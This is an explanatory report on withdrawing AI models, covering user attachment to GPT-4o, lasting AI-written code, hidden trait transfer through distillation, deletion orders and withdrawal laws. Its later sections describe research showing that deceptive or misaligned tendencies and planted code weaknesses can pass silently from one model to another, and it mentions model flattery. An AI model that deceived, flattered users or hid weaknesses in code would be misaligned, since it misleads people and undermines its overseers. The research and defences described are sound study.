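The first study replaced an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which found that Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to release software in the first two working days. The first study used more data and found no overall loss. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to do some recorded work on those two days, perhaps because they were no longer spending time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

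Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found that less experienced developers gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT. They argue that a few days is too short to show its effects, because software projects go through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. That could explain why a loss appeared only in the longer study. It could also explain the disagreement about novices, if novices got more done in the first days and then ran into problems they couldn't solve alone. But the two studies also used different comparison countries and measured output differently, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

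Neither result is a good estimate of what a ban would do now. The programmers had used ChatGPT for four months at most, and it often gave them wrong answers. They could still use GitHub's Copilot or get round the ban with software that hid their location. In 2026 far more people use far more capable models, so losing access would probably harm them much more.

### What developers can do beforehand

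Advance notice helps most when people use a model for work. In two weeks the translator can try her usual texts on another model and adjust her instructions. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users no notice in August 2025 and 15 days in 2026. It has since allowed more time for some models. In May 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 in 30 days and o3 in 90, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Developers who build on OpenAI's models tend to get more notice. They had about three months to leave the version of GPT-4o closest to the one in ChatGPT, and an older version remained available to them, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. It is odd to give individuals less time than companies, since they have fewer resources for adapting.

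It is less clear that notice helps people who are attached to a model. Posting in Wu's data peaked around the February retirement, which OpenAI had announced, rather than the August removal, which came without warning. But this comparison makes notice look less helpful than it may be, because OpenAI reversed the August removal within days and the campaign was better organised by February.

Naito recommends a short period in which the old and new models are both available, which would let users get to know the new one before losing the old. OpenAI similarly lets organisations turn on some older models for a limited time while they adapt (OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*).

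In an emergency, a developer can't give notice or provide an overlap. If it discovers that its model is encouraging suicidal users to harm themselves, it can't wait 90 days to withdraw the model. As with business customers, it should have warned users beforehand that this could happen and have a replacement ready. If many people confide in the model, the developer should also arrange for someone to respond to those who are distressed.

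The developer can let users export their conversations, saved instructions and anything else the service has stored about them. The translator could then give another company's model her glossary and examples of her style. An export helps less when a user is attached to a particular model. OpenAI moved old GPT-4o conversations to newer models, so people kept the text, but one user in Lai's sample wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Archives may still comfort people who want a record of what they have lost.

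The developer can also do less to encourage attachment from the start. It decides whether a model flatters people, as GPT-4o did after the April 2025 update that OpenAI rolled back, and whether the model presents itself as a companion. Some warmth is useful, and many people chose GPT-4o for it. OpenAI made GPT-4o easier to leave by giving later models a friendlier style and letting users adjust their warmth. But if people become attached to the newer models too, those will be just as hard to retire.

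A developer could gauge how attached its users are by looking for people who use one model every day for months or keep going back to it after a retirement notice, and by inviting users to take surveys. Naito suggests these signals because they don't require anyone to read private conversations. They are most useful early, when few people are attached and the developer can still change the model's behaviour without causing much distress.

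### Users' claims to continuity

Most of the protesters' demands would not prevent a developer from withdrawing a model. Wu found a specific demand in roughly 27,600 posts. In 46% of these, protesters wanted OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted GPT-4o to stay or return. They asked for a fairer transition in about 12%, and for compensation or some other remedy in only 1%.

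Users had a strong claim to advance notice. They had paid for the service and arranged part of their lives around it, and Altman had promised plenty of warning. Fifteen days is not plenty of warning for someone who has used a model daily for over a year. Users also know things a developer doesn't, such as which tasks the new model does worse, so OpenAI would have had a practical reason to consult them before deciding.

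Users have a weaker claim to keep the model for good, because accepting it would make every well-loved model permanent, including those with serious faults. About 4% of the posts that made demands asked for long-term preservation of GPT-4o or a way to run it independently, for example from published weights, which would have ruled out any later withdrawal.

There is some evidence that GPT-4o had a serious fault in recognising when a user was in crisis. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief and self-harm on GPT-4o and two smaller, newer models. An automated system scored the replies out of 10. The models were about equal on empathy, at 8.7 to 8.8. GPT-4o scored 8.4 on recognising a crisis, and GPT-5-mini scored 9.2. The gap was much wider in a conversation with a child who was self-harming, where GPT-4o scored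 3.6 in the early replies and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o did better at avoiding unsafe advice, scoring 9.7 to GPT-5-mini's 9.3.

These results don't show that the people who missed GPT-4o were wrong. A scripted conversation of ten messages can't reproduce a year of shared jokes, and the tests didn't include the full-size models that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. But if GPT-4o was slower to notice a crisis, the people who confided in it most were the most exposed to that fault.

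The campaign to keep GPT-4o doesn't show on its own that the model was harmful, since people also protest when they lose something good for them. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that the campaign was evidence against the model, because it had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. The developer still needs separate evidence of harm, such as tests of how the model responds to someone in danger. It can't rely on user complaints, because people who love a model are unlikely to ask for its withdrawal even when it is harming them.

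## Code, data and derivative models that outlast a withdrawn model

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the programs and documents that people had made with it stayed in use. Withdrawing a model stops it from producing anything new, but its code remains in running software, its text remains in documents and databases, and other models trained on its outputs remain. Most of this is worth keeping. But if a developer withdraws a model because of a subtle fault, users may need to look for that fault in everything the model produced for them.

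### How much code AI agents write

A repository stores a project's code and the history of every change to it. For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of AI agents. The agents they could identify made over 320,000 commits a month at their peak. In projects with at least one such commit, the agents' share of activity (excluding simple bots) grew from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

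The true share is higher, because agents often leave no trace. Some commit under their own account, some add a line to the commit message, and others work under the programmer's name. Searching for the account of Anthropic's Claude Code turned up 28,154 commits. When Khosravani and Mockus also searched commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, so the first search had missed 97% of them. OpenAI's Codex mostly works through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting. Another dataset contained 814,522 pull requests opened by Codex, but only 843 commits were marked as its work. Projects often squash a pull request into a single commit, which erases the agent's name.

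### How long the code lasts

If programmers soon replaced most AI-written code, much of a faulty model's code would disappear without anyone having to find it. The software analytics company GitClear raised this possibility by reporting that, as AI assistants spread, programmers were rewriting more code within two weeks of adding it.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects from the day each line was accepted until somebody changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. With every pull request given equal weight, people had changed 28.0% of the AI-written lines and 34.5% of the human-written ones. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), so at any given time an AI-written line was about 17% less likely to change than a human-written line in the same project. When every line counted equally, a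 few enormous pull requests dominated the results and the difference was no longer statistically significant. By either method, more than 70% of the AI-written lines were still unchanged after at least five months.

Code can last because it is good or because programmers avoid changing it. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by AI agents with 508 created by people. In the first month, the AI files received about half as many changes as the human-written ones, and people made 83% of later changes to the AI files. Sawada and colleagues warn that programmers may be avoiding code they find hard to understand, and that some of the files may not be in use.

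Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They identified AI code by comments in which programmers admitted to using AI, such as "generated by ChatGPT". This code received more follow-up changes than human code over 30 and 90 days, although a minority of cases accounted for most of the difference. But their human code came from stable periods before each project's first admitted use of AI, so it may have received unusually few changes. Rahman and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using AI and human code that projects accepted within a few months of each other, though some of their "human" code was probably written with unmarked help from AI.

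Faults in AI-written code can last as well. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits. They found 484,366 new problems, of which 89% were untidy code that would be harder to maintain. Of the problems they could track, 22.7% remained in the latest versions of the projects, and the share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old. The AI tools fixed slightly more untidy code than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. For example, in December 2024 an agent called Devin wrote a web request with no time limit, which could leave a program waiting forever, and the request was still there when Liu and colleagues checked.

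These figures don't show that people would have done better, because Liu and colleagues had no human code for comparison. Mao and colleagues compared the two, and their checker raised fewer alerts per thousand lines for AI code (10.0) than for human code (13.6). High-risk alerts were about equally common in both.

### Why unlabelled code is hard to find again

Suppose a developer withdraws a coding model after discovering that it sometimes leaves out a check on who is allowed to see a customer's data. The online retailer has 40,000 commits from the past year. AI tools wrote 10,000 of them, and the faulty model wrote 300. If a programmer needs half an hour to review each commit, the work takes:

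| What the retailer's labels record | Commits to review | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model | 300 | 150 |
| Only that an AI tool wrote the code | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Nothing | 40,000 | 20,000 |

Even projects that label AI code often name only the tool. GitHub's Copilot offered several Claude models in June 2026, so the word "Copilot" in a commit message doesn't show whether Fable 5 wrote the code. Labels can also be wrong. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 pull requests attributed to agents and found that people had made all the substantive changes in 6% of them and some of the changes in another 22%.

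The retailer can't rely on the style of the code either. Mao and colleagues compared AI and human code on 77 measures and found that most differences in structure were small.

If the fault has a recognisable form, the retailer doesn't need to know who wrote each piece of code. An automatic checker can search all the retailer's code for faults such as database queries that include a customer's text without cleaning it first. Labels matter most when the fault is hard to recognise, which is most likely if somebody deliberately trained the model to plant weaknesses.

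### How outputs enter documents and training data

The retailer's customer service agent writes a summary of each conversation in the customer's record. One summary wrongly states that a customer isn't entitled to return a faulty kettle. In August, after the retailer has withdrawn the agent, an employee reads the summary and refuses the customer again. Another employee copies the supposed rule into the new training manual. Nothing in the manual shows that the rule came from the agent, and correcting the customer's record won't correct the manual.

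If the retailer's website repeats the rule, another company may use the page to train a new model. Outsiders often can't check whether this has happened, because the developer hasn't disclosed its training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

A model can also influence training data without writing any of it. Developers now use models to filter text, choose the better of two answers and grade other models' work, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tested logit-linear selection, a method that starts with existing pairs of better and worse answers. A model scores each pair with and without an instruction such as "You love owls", and the researchers keep the pairs for which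 the instruction most strengthens the model's preference for the better answer. Training another model on those pairs can give it a preference for owls, although the first model wrote none of the text. Deleting everything a withdrawn model wrote would therefore not remove the effects of the data it selected.

### Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

Developers can make a new model from an old one by fine-tuning the old model on new data, merging it with other models or distilling it. Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. For example, if a weight is 0.20 in one model and 0.40 in another, an equal merge sets it to 0.30. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher.

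Fine-tuning and merging require a model's weights, but distillation requires only its outputs. A developer that hosts its model can therefore stop outsiders from merging it, and any versions that customers have fine-tuned on the developer's servers disappear when it withdraws the original. But it can't withdraw a student model that another company has trained on the original's outputs.

Even a website that hosts derivative models has little power to withdraw them. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models that reproduce real people, which users had been using to make sexual images without consent. It gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. Other users organised an archive and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real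 People*. They could find the copies by each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Hugging Face could use the same hashes to find and remove exact copies, but changing a single weight would change the hash. Advance notice helps people prepare to lose a hosted model, but in this case it also helped users keep models that Civitai wanted to remove.

### Subliminal learning

A student model can also acquire traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite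 animal, this student answers "owl" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

The effect can be very strong. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. A student named cats 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on to its weights, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights instead.

Researchers disagree about what this difference means. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and takes little compute. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues argue that this pattern came from training settings that were unsuitable for some sizes. After they tuned the learning rate for each size, smaller add-ons consistently transferred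 more. Training all the weights also transferred the trait if the student had far more data, so calling the effect a LoRA artifact seems too strong.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends on context. One student trained to prefer wolves named them 50% of the time when it had the same opening instructions as in training, but only 13% of the time without any. The untrained model named them 9% of the time. A developer that tests a student under the wrong instructions could therefore miss a trait the student has acquired.

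Cloud and colleagues found transfer only when teacher and student began as the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer can occur without a shared starting point, but that sharing one makes a large difference. They trained many small students on a teacher's numbers and control students on numbers from an unbiased model, then counted how many of the teacher's students named its favourite animal with a higher probability than any control student did.

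| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for Pythia models with 160 million weights, which are tiny by current standards. Other researchers have transferred preferences between larger models of different families using ordinary text instead of numbers. But Feng and colleagues note that such text can contain faint hints of the preference that a careful reader often notices, so the student models may have learned partly from the text's meaning.

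*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why the shared start matters. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly alters the numbers it chooses. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the love of owls. The same shift affects another model's numbers differently. When Blank and colleagues pushed an OLMo model towards a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with the same trait had written.

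The greatest risk from a withdrawn model is probably that its flaws pass to its own developer's next model. Suppose a developer withdraws a model that has a hidden tendency to deceive, but keeps its correct solutions to mathematics problems and uses them to train a replacement from the same starting weights. The solutions might pass on the tendency even if they look perfect. This would be less likely if a competitor trained a different model on them. Most of the evidence concerns small models' preferences for particular animals, but Cloud and colleagues also found that misaligned behaviour could spread this way.

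### Finding and blocking hidden traits

Developers can try to prevent the transfer during training. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalised the student whenever its predictions moved away from the original model's. The penalty was strong for the first third of training, then faded to zero. In students that learned from the teacher's mathematical reasoning, it cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. The students kept almost all their improvement in mathematics (22.2 points instead of 23.0), though one model, Llama 3, lost about 7 points of its gain.

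Feng and colleagues found that several other penalties for changing a student model too much strengthened the transfer. Both results may be right, because the penalties and settings differed, but a developer can't assume that keeping a student close to its original will protect it.

It is also possible to search for a trait without knowing what it is. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, have one teacher produce datasets for several unrelated tasks, then fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each. A trait should change every copy in much the same way, while useful skills change them by different amounts. If *Δ* is the average change in the weights and *S* measures how the changes vary between copies, the trait's estimated direction is proportional to

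*S*⁻¹*Δ*

In the simplest case this means dividing each average change by its variance. Suppose the trait changes the weights by 1 on average with a variance of 0.01, and skill in mathematics changes them by 10 with a variance of 25. Dividing gives 100 for the trait and 0.4 for mathematics. The researchers then exaggerate the resulting direction and read the model's answers. In their tests the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated conversations, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The method always produces some direction, even when there is no trait, so someone has to interpret the result. It can also miss a trait that affects only some tasks.

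*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) examines the data instead of the student, using a program that searches for the instruction that would best explain the teacher's outputs. The program identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, sometimes from data that had not changed a student. A developer could run this check on a withdrawn model's outputs before reusing them. The check was less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its internal activity instead of instructing it.

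### Tracing a model's ancestry

The descendants of a withdrawn open-weight model can be hard to trace. Hugging Face had nearly three million model repositories in July 2026. Each has an optional field for naming the model it came from, and nobody verifies what is entered. More than 60% of the models name no parent, according to a measurement cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

Their tool infers a model's ancestry from its weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights still resemble its parent's. The tool compares weights sampled from the same positions in every model, reading at most 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. In a test on 15 real models, it identified the correct parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates, and it made no false matches in 107 comparisons with other models.

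The tool can also estimate how much of each parent model went into a merged model. If a merge is 30% one parent and 70% another, each sampled weight mixes the parents' corresponding weights in roughly those proportions, so the tool can solve for them. For one published merge, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values.

These results are impressive for a test that needs so few resources, although the sample is small and people can disguise a model's weights. The tool can't detect distillation, because the student model doesn't inherit its teacher's weights. Only records of the training data or tests of the student's behaviour could link the two. If the student is a hosted model, outsiders can't examine its weights at all.

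### Unlearning and deletion orders

A developer that finds a model has learned from data it shouldn't have can try machine unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never seen that data. The surest method is to retrain the model without the data, but this may take as much computation as the original training. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation in 2021. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Removing one document then means retraining only one of those models, which takes about 5% of the original computation. The developer has to choose this design before training starts, and it saves no computation if a withdrawn model's outputs are scattered through all 20 parts.

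Other methods adjust the finished weights, which takes little compute but may hide knowledge without removing it. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models treated with methods meant to preserve their other abilities still had 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten. After the researchers compressed the weights, a routine step for saving memory, the figure rose to 83%.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which had used customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent, to delete both the photos and the resulting models. In 2022 it imposed similar terms on WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from children. In 2023 it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face recognition images and the models built on them, and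 to tell other companies that held them to do the same.

Deleting a model stops a company from profiting from data it should never have had, which is a good reason to delete it even if it works perfectly. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC also alleged that the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. An order can therefore remove a faulty model from the company that runs it, but it can't recover weights that other people have already downloaded. The company also has to know which of its models used the data, so poor records can prevent it from complying even when it tries to.

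### What to record before release

Some of these remedies work years later, while others depend on records that nobody can reconstruct.

| Remedy | What it helps to find | When it must begin |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and logs that name the exact model | Code, documents and database entries | Before first use |
| Records of parents and training data | Derivative models, including distilled ones | Before training each derivative |
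| Comparison of weights | Fine-tuned and merged models | At any time, if the weights are available |
| Search for a known fault | Code or text in which the fault is recognisable | At any time |

The retailer's software should add the labels automatically, since busy employees will forget. For each output, it could record the exact model version, the date, the instruction and where the output went. The labels also have to survive when programmers combine several changes into one. They wouldn't track text that someone copies into a private document, but they would have linked the mistaken summary in the customer's record to the agent.

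Labels do create more records to protect, and programmers may hide their use of AI if colleagues distrust labelled code. But a popular model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of projects, so there is more reason to trace its code than a former employee's, whose mistakes affect one company. Companies don't usually track down everything a former employee wrote.

A company that has traced a model's outputs will usually have good reason to keep them. Rahman and colleagues found that bug fixes made up a similar share of the changes to AI code (36%) and human code (33%), so AI code doesn't seem to survive merely because its bugs are found later. Deleting the retailer's 300 commits could break features that programmers have since built on them. If a developer retires a model to simplify its product, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the model's users have no new reason to distrust the code they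 wrote with it.

The case for deletion is strongest when the leftover is itself harmful, such as a model for making sexual images of a real person. It is also strong when a model may have deliberately put weaknesses in code. Passing a review is then weak evidence that the code is safe, so the retailer might reasonably rewrite the parts that handle payments even if it finds nothing wrong with them.

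## Who can order a withdrawal and what holds them back

A customer can stop using a hosted model, but only the developer can withdraw it from everyone, by choice or on a government's order. Customers, developers and governments all have reasons to delay.

### What developers promise

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares twelve of these frameworks and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine. Most of these conditions are about whether to launch a model. Amazon, for example, promises not to deploy a model whose dangerous abilities it can't contain. That promise doesn't specify what Amazon would do if it discovered such abilities after launch.

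| Developer | Trigger | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 version) | It can't put the required safeguards, or adequate temporary ones, in place | Withdraw the model and substitute a less capable one |
| Microsoft | It finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce | Pause development and deployment |
| G42 | It can't reach the necessary level of protection | Restrict deployment |
| Meta | The model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack | Don't release it |
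| xAI | The model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted questions about biology and chemistry | Treat the risk of deployment as unacceptable |

Only Anthropic's 2025 promise explicitly covered a model already in use. It let the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve temporary safeguards, and committed the company to act "promptly", without giving a number of days. Anthropic has since replaced that version and dropped its related pledge to pause, so the 2025 text is mainly useful as an example of how specific such a promise can be.

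At OpenAI, the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision to deploy, after advice from an internal safety group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, describes teams responsible for containing safety incidents. Its section on incidents does not explicitly promise to withdraw a model, and it sets no deadline for containing the harm. OpenAI does record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. It could turn those conditions into triggers for withdrawal by deciding in advance what it will do if one occurs.

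xAI's numerical limits are the easiest to check, but a number can be too generous. The company also accepts a model for deployment if it is dishonest in less than half of its answers on a test called MASK.

### What governments can order

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to order a withdrawal. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as one behind ChatGPT, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Developers' duties under this part of the Act began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It may first discuss the problem with the developer and turn any promises the developer offers into binding commitments. The Act requires the measure to be necessary and appropriate but sets no risk threshold for a withdrawal.

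A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' worth, so the fine alone might not persuade a company to give up its main product for several months.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The people overseeing the system must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as lifts. National authorities can order a provider to withdraw a system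 that breaks the rules, and the provider has at most 15 working days to comply.

Three US states have laws on the most capable models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. None of them requires a developer to be able to withdraw a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes all three as transparency legislation.

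SB 53 can make a large developer's promise to withdraw a model enforceable, because the developer must follow the framework it publishes or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer decides how much to promise, and it can change the framework if it publishes its reasons. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer to promise as little as possible.

California came close to a stronger rule in 2024. Under SB 1047, developers of the most expensive models could not have started training until they had built in a way to shut the models down promptly. They would also have had to state when they would use it and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The duty would have covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would not have required anyone to recall downloaded weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting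 that it singled out large models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

The federal government has no law designed for withdrawing a model, and it relied on export controls for the June 2026 directive against Anthropic (Global Government Forum, *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, 2026). It can also influence companies informally. That month it set up a voluntary review of new models before release, but the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the review is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The administration then asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026).

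### What customers can do

A customer usually sees too little of a model's behaviour to judge whether everyone should stop using it. Suppose a model gives two dangerous answers a month to each of 1,000 retailers. Each retailer may dismiss its two as bad luck, and the developer will learn of all 2,000 only if the retailers report them. A contract could require customers to report serious errors and the developer to tell them what others have found. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will require an organisation that thinks such a system endangers people's health, safety or rights to suspend its use and inform both the provider and the authorities.

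Large customers have more influence. Amazon set off the June suspension by reporting a fault to officials. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude, by contrast, left it available to everyone outside the government and its contractors.

### Why a developer hesitates

A developer rarely knows for certain that its model is dangerous. If it cares only about its own losses, it will withdraw the model when the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss it would bear, exceeds the cost of withdrawal. The probability at which it acts is therefore

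*p* = *C* / *L*

where *C* is the withdrawal cost and *L* is the developer's own share of the harm. The table starts from the earlier two-period example, in which the harm was 100 and withdrawal cost 15. The other figures are invented.

| Developer's situation | Withdrawal cost | Loss it would bear | Withdraws if harm is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bears all the harm | 15 | 100 | 15% |
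| Other people bear most of the harm | 15 | 40 | 38% |
| Customers would also leave for rivals | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| Insurance then pays 20 of the withdrawal cost | 10 | 40 | 25% |

Debt can make even a short interruption dangerous for a developer. Suppose a model earns its developer $100 million a week, and the developer owes $60 million a week to lenders and data centres. A three-week withdrawal would cost the developer $300 million in revenue, and it would still owe $180 million in payments. Some loans also let the lender demand early repayment if the borrower's revenue drops too far. Contracts that guarantee customers the service will be available can add to the cost.

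Amodei gave a sense of the pressure from rivals in November 2026, when he revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), but one morning's trading is weak evidence. A withdrawal would also interrupt the income from current models, which postponing a future one doesn't do.

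The threat of lawsuits can push a developer toward a withdrawal or away from one. If it expects to pay for the harm its model causes, *L* rises and it should act sooner. But its lawyers may worry that a withdrawal will look like an admission of fault. American federal courts reduce this problem because they generally don't allow safety measures taken after the harm as proof of negligence or a defect. The rule doesn't cover earlier emails in which staff warned about the fault, so a company may prefer that nobody investigates closely.

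### Deciding before release

A developer can make withdrawal easier by setting the conditions for it before it has anything to lose. A useful condition specifies a measurement, a person and a deadline. For example, a rule might require the head of safety to restrict a model within 24 hours if it gives dangerous medical advice in more than one in 10,000 relevant conversations in any week. The head of safety then doesn't have to persuade the sales department during a crisis or take the blame for lost revenue.

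The developer can also reduce its own cost of withdrawing a model. Its service terms can allow it to suspend a model for safety reasons without compensating customers. This moves the cost to customers, who may want a lower price or a tested replacement in return. Insurance, which food companies and carmakers can already buy for product recalls, spreads the cost more widely. An insurer would want the policy to define clearly what triggers a payout, since otherwise a developer could release models carelessly and claim for each withdrawal.

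Independent sign-off works best if the approval expires. Suppose a safety committee whose pay doesn't depend on sales must renew its approval of a model every 90 days. If its members can't agree, the model goes offline, whereas under the usual arrangement it would keep running. But a committee could withdraw a useful model just by being slow, so customers would need warning that the approval might lapse.

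Voluntary triggers are weakest when they are about to apply. OpenAI began rewriting its main safety framework in August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra had come close to its critical threshold for hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A better understanding of the risk can justify revising a threshold, but outsiders will find the reasons more convincing if someone other than the developer has to approve the change.

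### The dispute over government power

On June 10, 2026, two days before the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. His proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework for legislators. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could act if:

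- a company hadn't published the required reports and evaluations;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator hadn't had enough time or access;
- an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests several protections against abuse of these powers, and legislators could combine them. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy. In an emergency, its order could take effect at once but lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another option would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

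That last protection would probably have ruled out the June directive, which followed reports from other companies about a jailbreak. It could also delay a justified withdrawal. If the outside evaluator missed a danger that the agency's own experts could see, the agency would have to wait for another evaluation. An emergency order that a court must quickly review seems a better compromise, because officials could act first but would have to show their evidence soon afterwards.

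*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a broader law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of development. The government could block training and internal use as well as public releases, through a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. A waiting period is practical because it applies without anyone having to prove that a model is dangerous.

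David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that it would favour large developers, which can absorb the fixed costs, over the many small companies that customise models, which can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The revenue and spending limits in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most start-ups, which answers much of this objection. But start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden, as Lawfare notes, and a small company that builds on a large developer's model would still lose its product if the government withdrew that model.

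Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks has also argued that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. He is right that any developer can withdraw its own model today. But if it acts alone, its customers can move to a rival whose model has the same fault, so a rule that binds every developer removes one of the main reasons to hesitate.

Other critics think Amodei is the wrong person to design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. This is a good reason to have other people write the law, but it doesn't show that the government should lack the power.

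Political misuse is the more serious worry. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused its contract terms, and an administration could use a power to withdraw models in the same way. Anthropic's framework would prohibit treating developers differently for reasons unrelated to the risks of their models and give them a fast appeal to the courts. Developers would still be exposed to political pressure without such a law, because the government has already shown that it can take a model offline using export controls, which have far fewer safeguards.

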